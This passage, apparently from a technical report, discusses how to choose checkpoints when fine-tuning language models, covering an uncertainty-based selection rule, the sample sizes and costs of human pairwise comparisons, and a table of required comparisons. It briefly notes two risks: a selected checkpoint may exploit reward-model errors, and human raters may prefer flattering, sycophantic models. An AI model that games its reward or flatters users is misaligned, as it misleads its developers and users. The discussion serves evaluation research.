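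Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, choose checkpoints from the training log. For each checkpoint, they look at the last 100 training steps and find the few percent of questions on which the model was least sure of its answers, measured by average log-probability per token. They then keep the checkpoint with the highest average reward on those questions. The method takes almost no extra computation because the training program already records all the data it needs.

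The researchers tested the rule only on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Across three training datasets, it found the best or joint-best checkpoint in 6, 9 and 5 of 12 comparisons, more often than any rival rule. Choosing by reward on separate validation questions did so in 4 of 12 comparisons on the first dataset and none on the second. But the researchers had used accuracy on MATH-500, one of their four tests, to choose the percentage of questions to count, which gave their rule an advantage on that test.

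The results may not carry over to preference tuning. A high reward on a difficult checkable problem means that the model solved it. But a reward model may misjudge the answers the tuned model is least sure of, because they are unfamiliar, so the rule could pick the checkpoint that exploits those errors most.

### Human comparisons of a few finalists

Moskovitz and colleagues mention the direct solution of collecting fresh human ratings throughout training and stopping when the ratings decline, but they consider it expensive. A cheaper method, similar to what Meta did for Llama 2, is to narrow a sweep to two or three models using automated scores and then have people compare those.

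The number of comparisons needed depends on how close the finalists are. Suppose people would prefer one model's answers 55% of the time in the long run. With n comparisons and no ties, the standard error is about 0.5/√n, so a measured rate of 55% becomes statistically significant at n = 384. But the measured rate would fall below 55% about half the time, and the test would then miss the difference. For an 80% chance of a significant result when the true rate is w, the developer needs

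n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5) ]²

which is about 780 for w = 0.55. Choosing between two finalists doesn't require statistical significance, though, because the developer has to release one of them anyway. The last column gives the smaller number needed for the better model to come out ahead 95% of the time.

| True preference for the better model | Comparisons for an 80% chance of significance | Comparisons for a 95% chance of leading |
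| --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 4,900 | 1,690 |
| 55% | 780 | 270 |
| 60% | 190 | 65 |
| 65% | 85 | 27 |

These figures assume that each comparison uses a different prompt. 780 judgments on 100 prompts would provide less information, since judgments of the same two answers tend to agree.

Dubois and colleagues paid their crowdworkers about 30 cents a comparison. At that rate, 780 comparisons would cost roughly $235, and comparing each pair among three finalists would cost about $700. Comparing every pair among the 27 models in a sweep would mean 351 pairs and cost more than $80,000, so most models have to be eliminated using the automated score. It is better to compare the finalists directly with each other, because detecting the same difference by comparing each with a common baseline would take about 1,570 comparisons per model.

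People still see only the models that the proxy scores highest. If the proxy overrates length, the top three models may all be wordy, and people can only choose the least wordy of them. A developer could instead take the best-scoring model from each of three ranges of answer length or KL divergence, so that people also judge how far fine-tuning should move the model from its starting point.

Even 780 quick comparisons might confirm the choice of a flattering finalist, since participants in PRISM-X tended to rate more sycophantic models higher.
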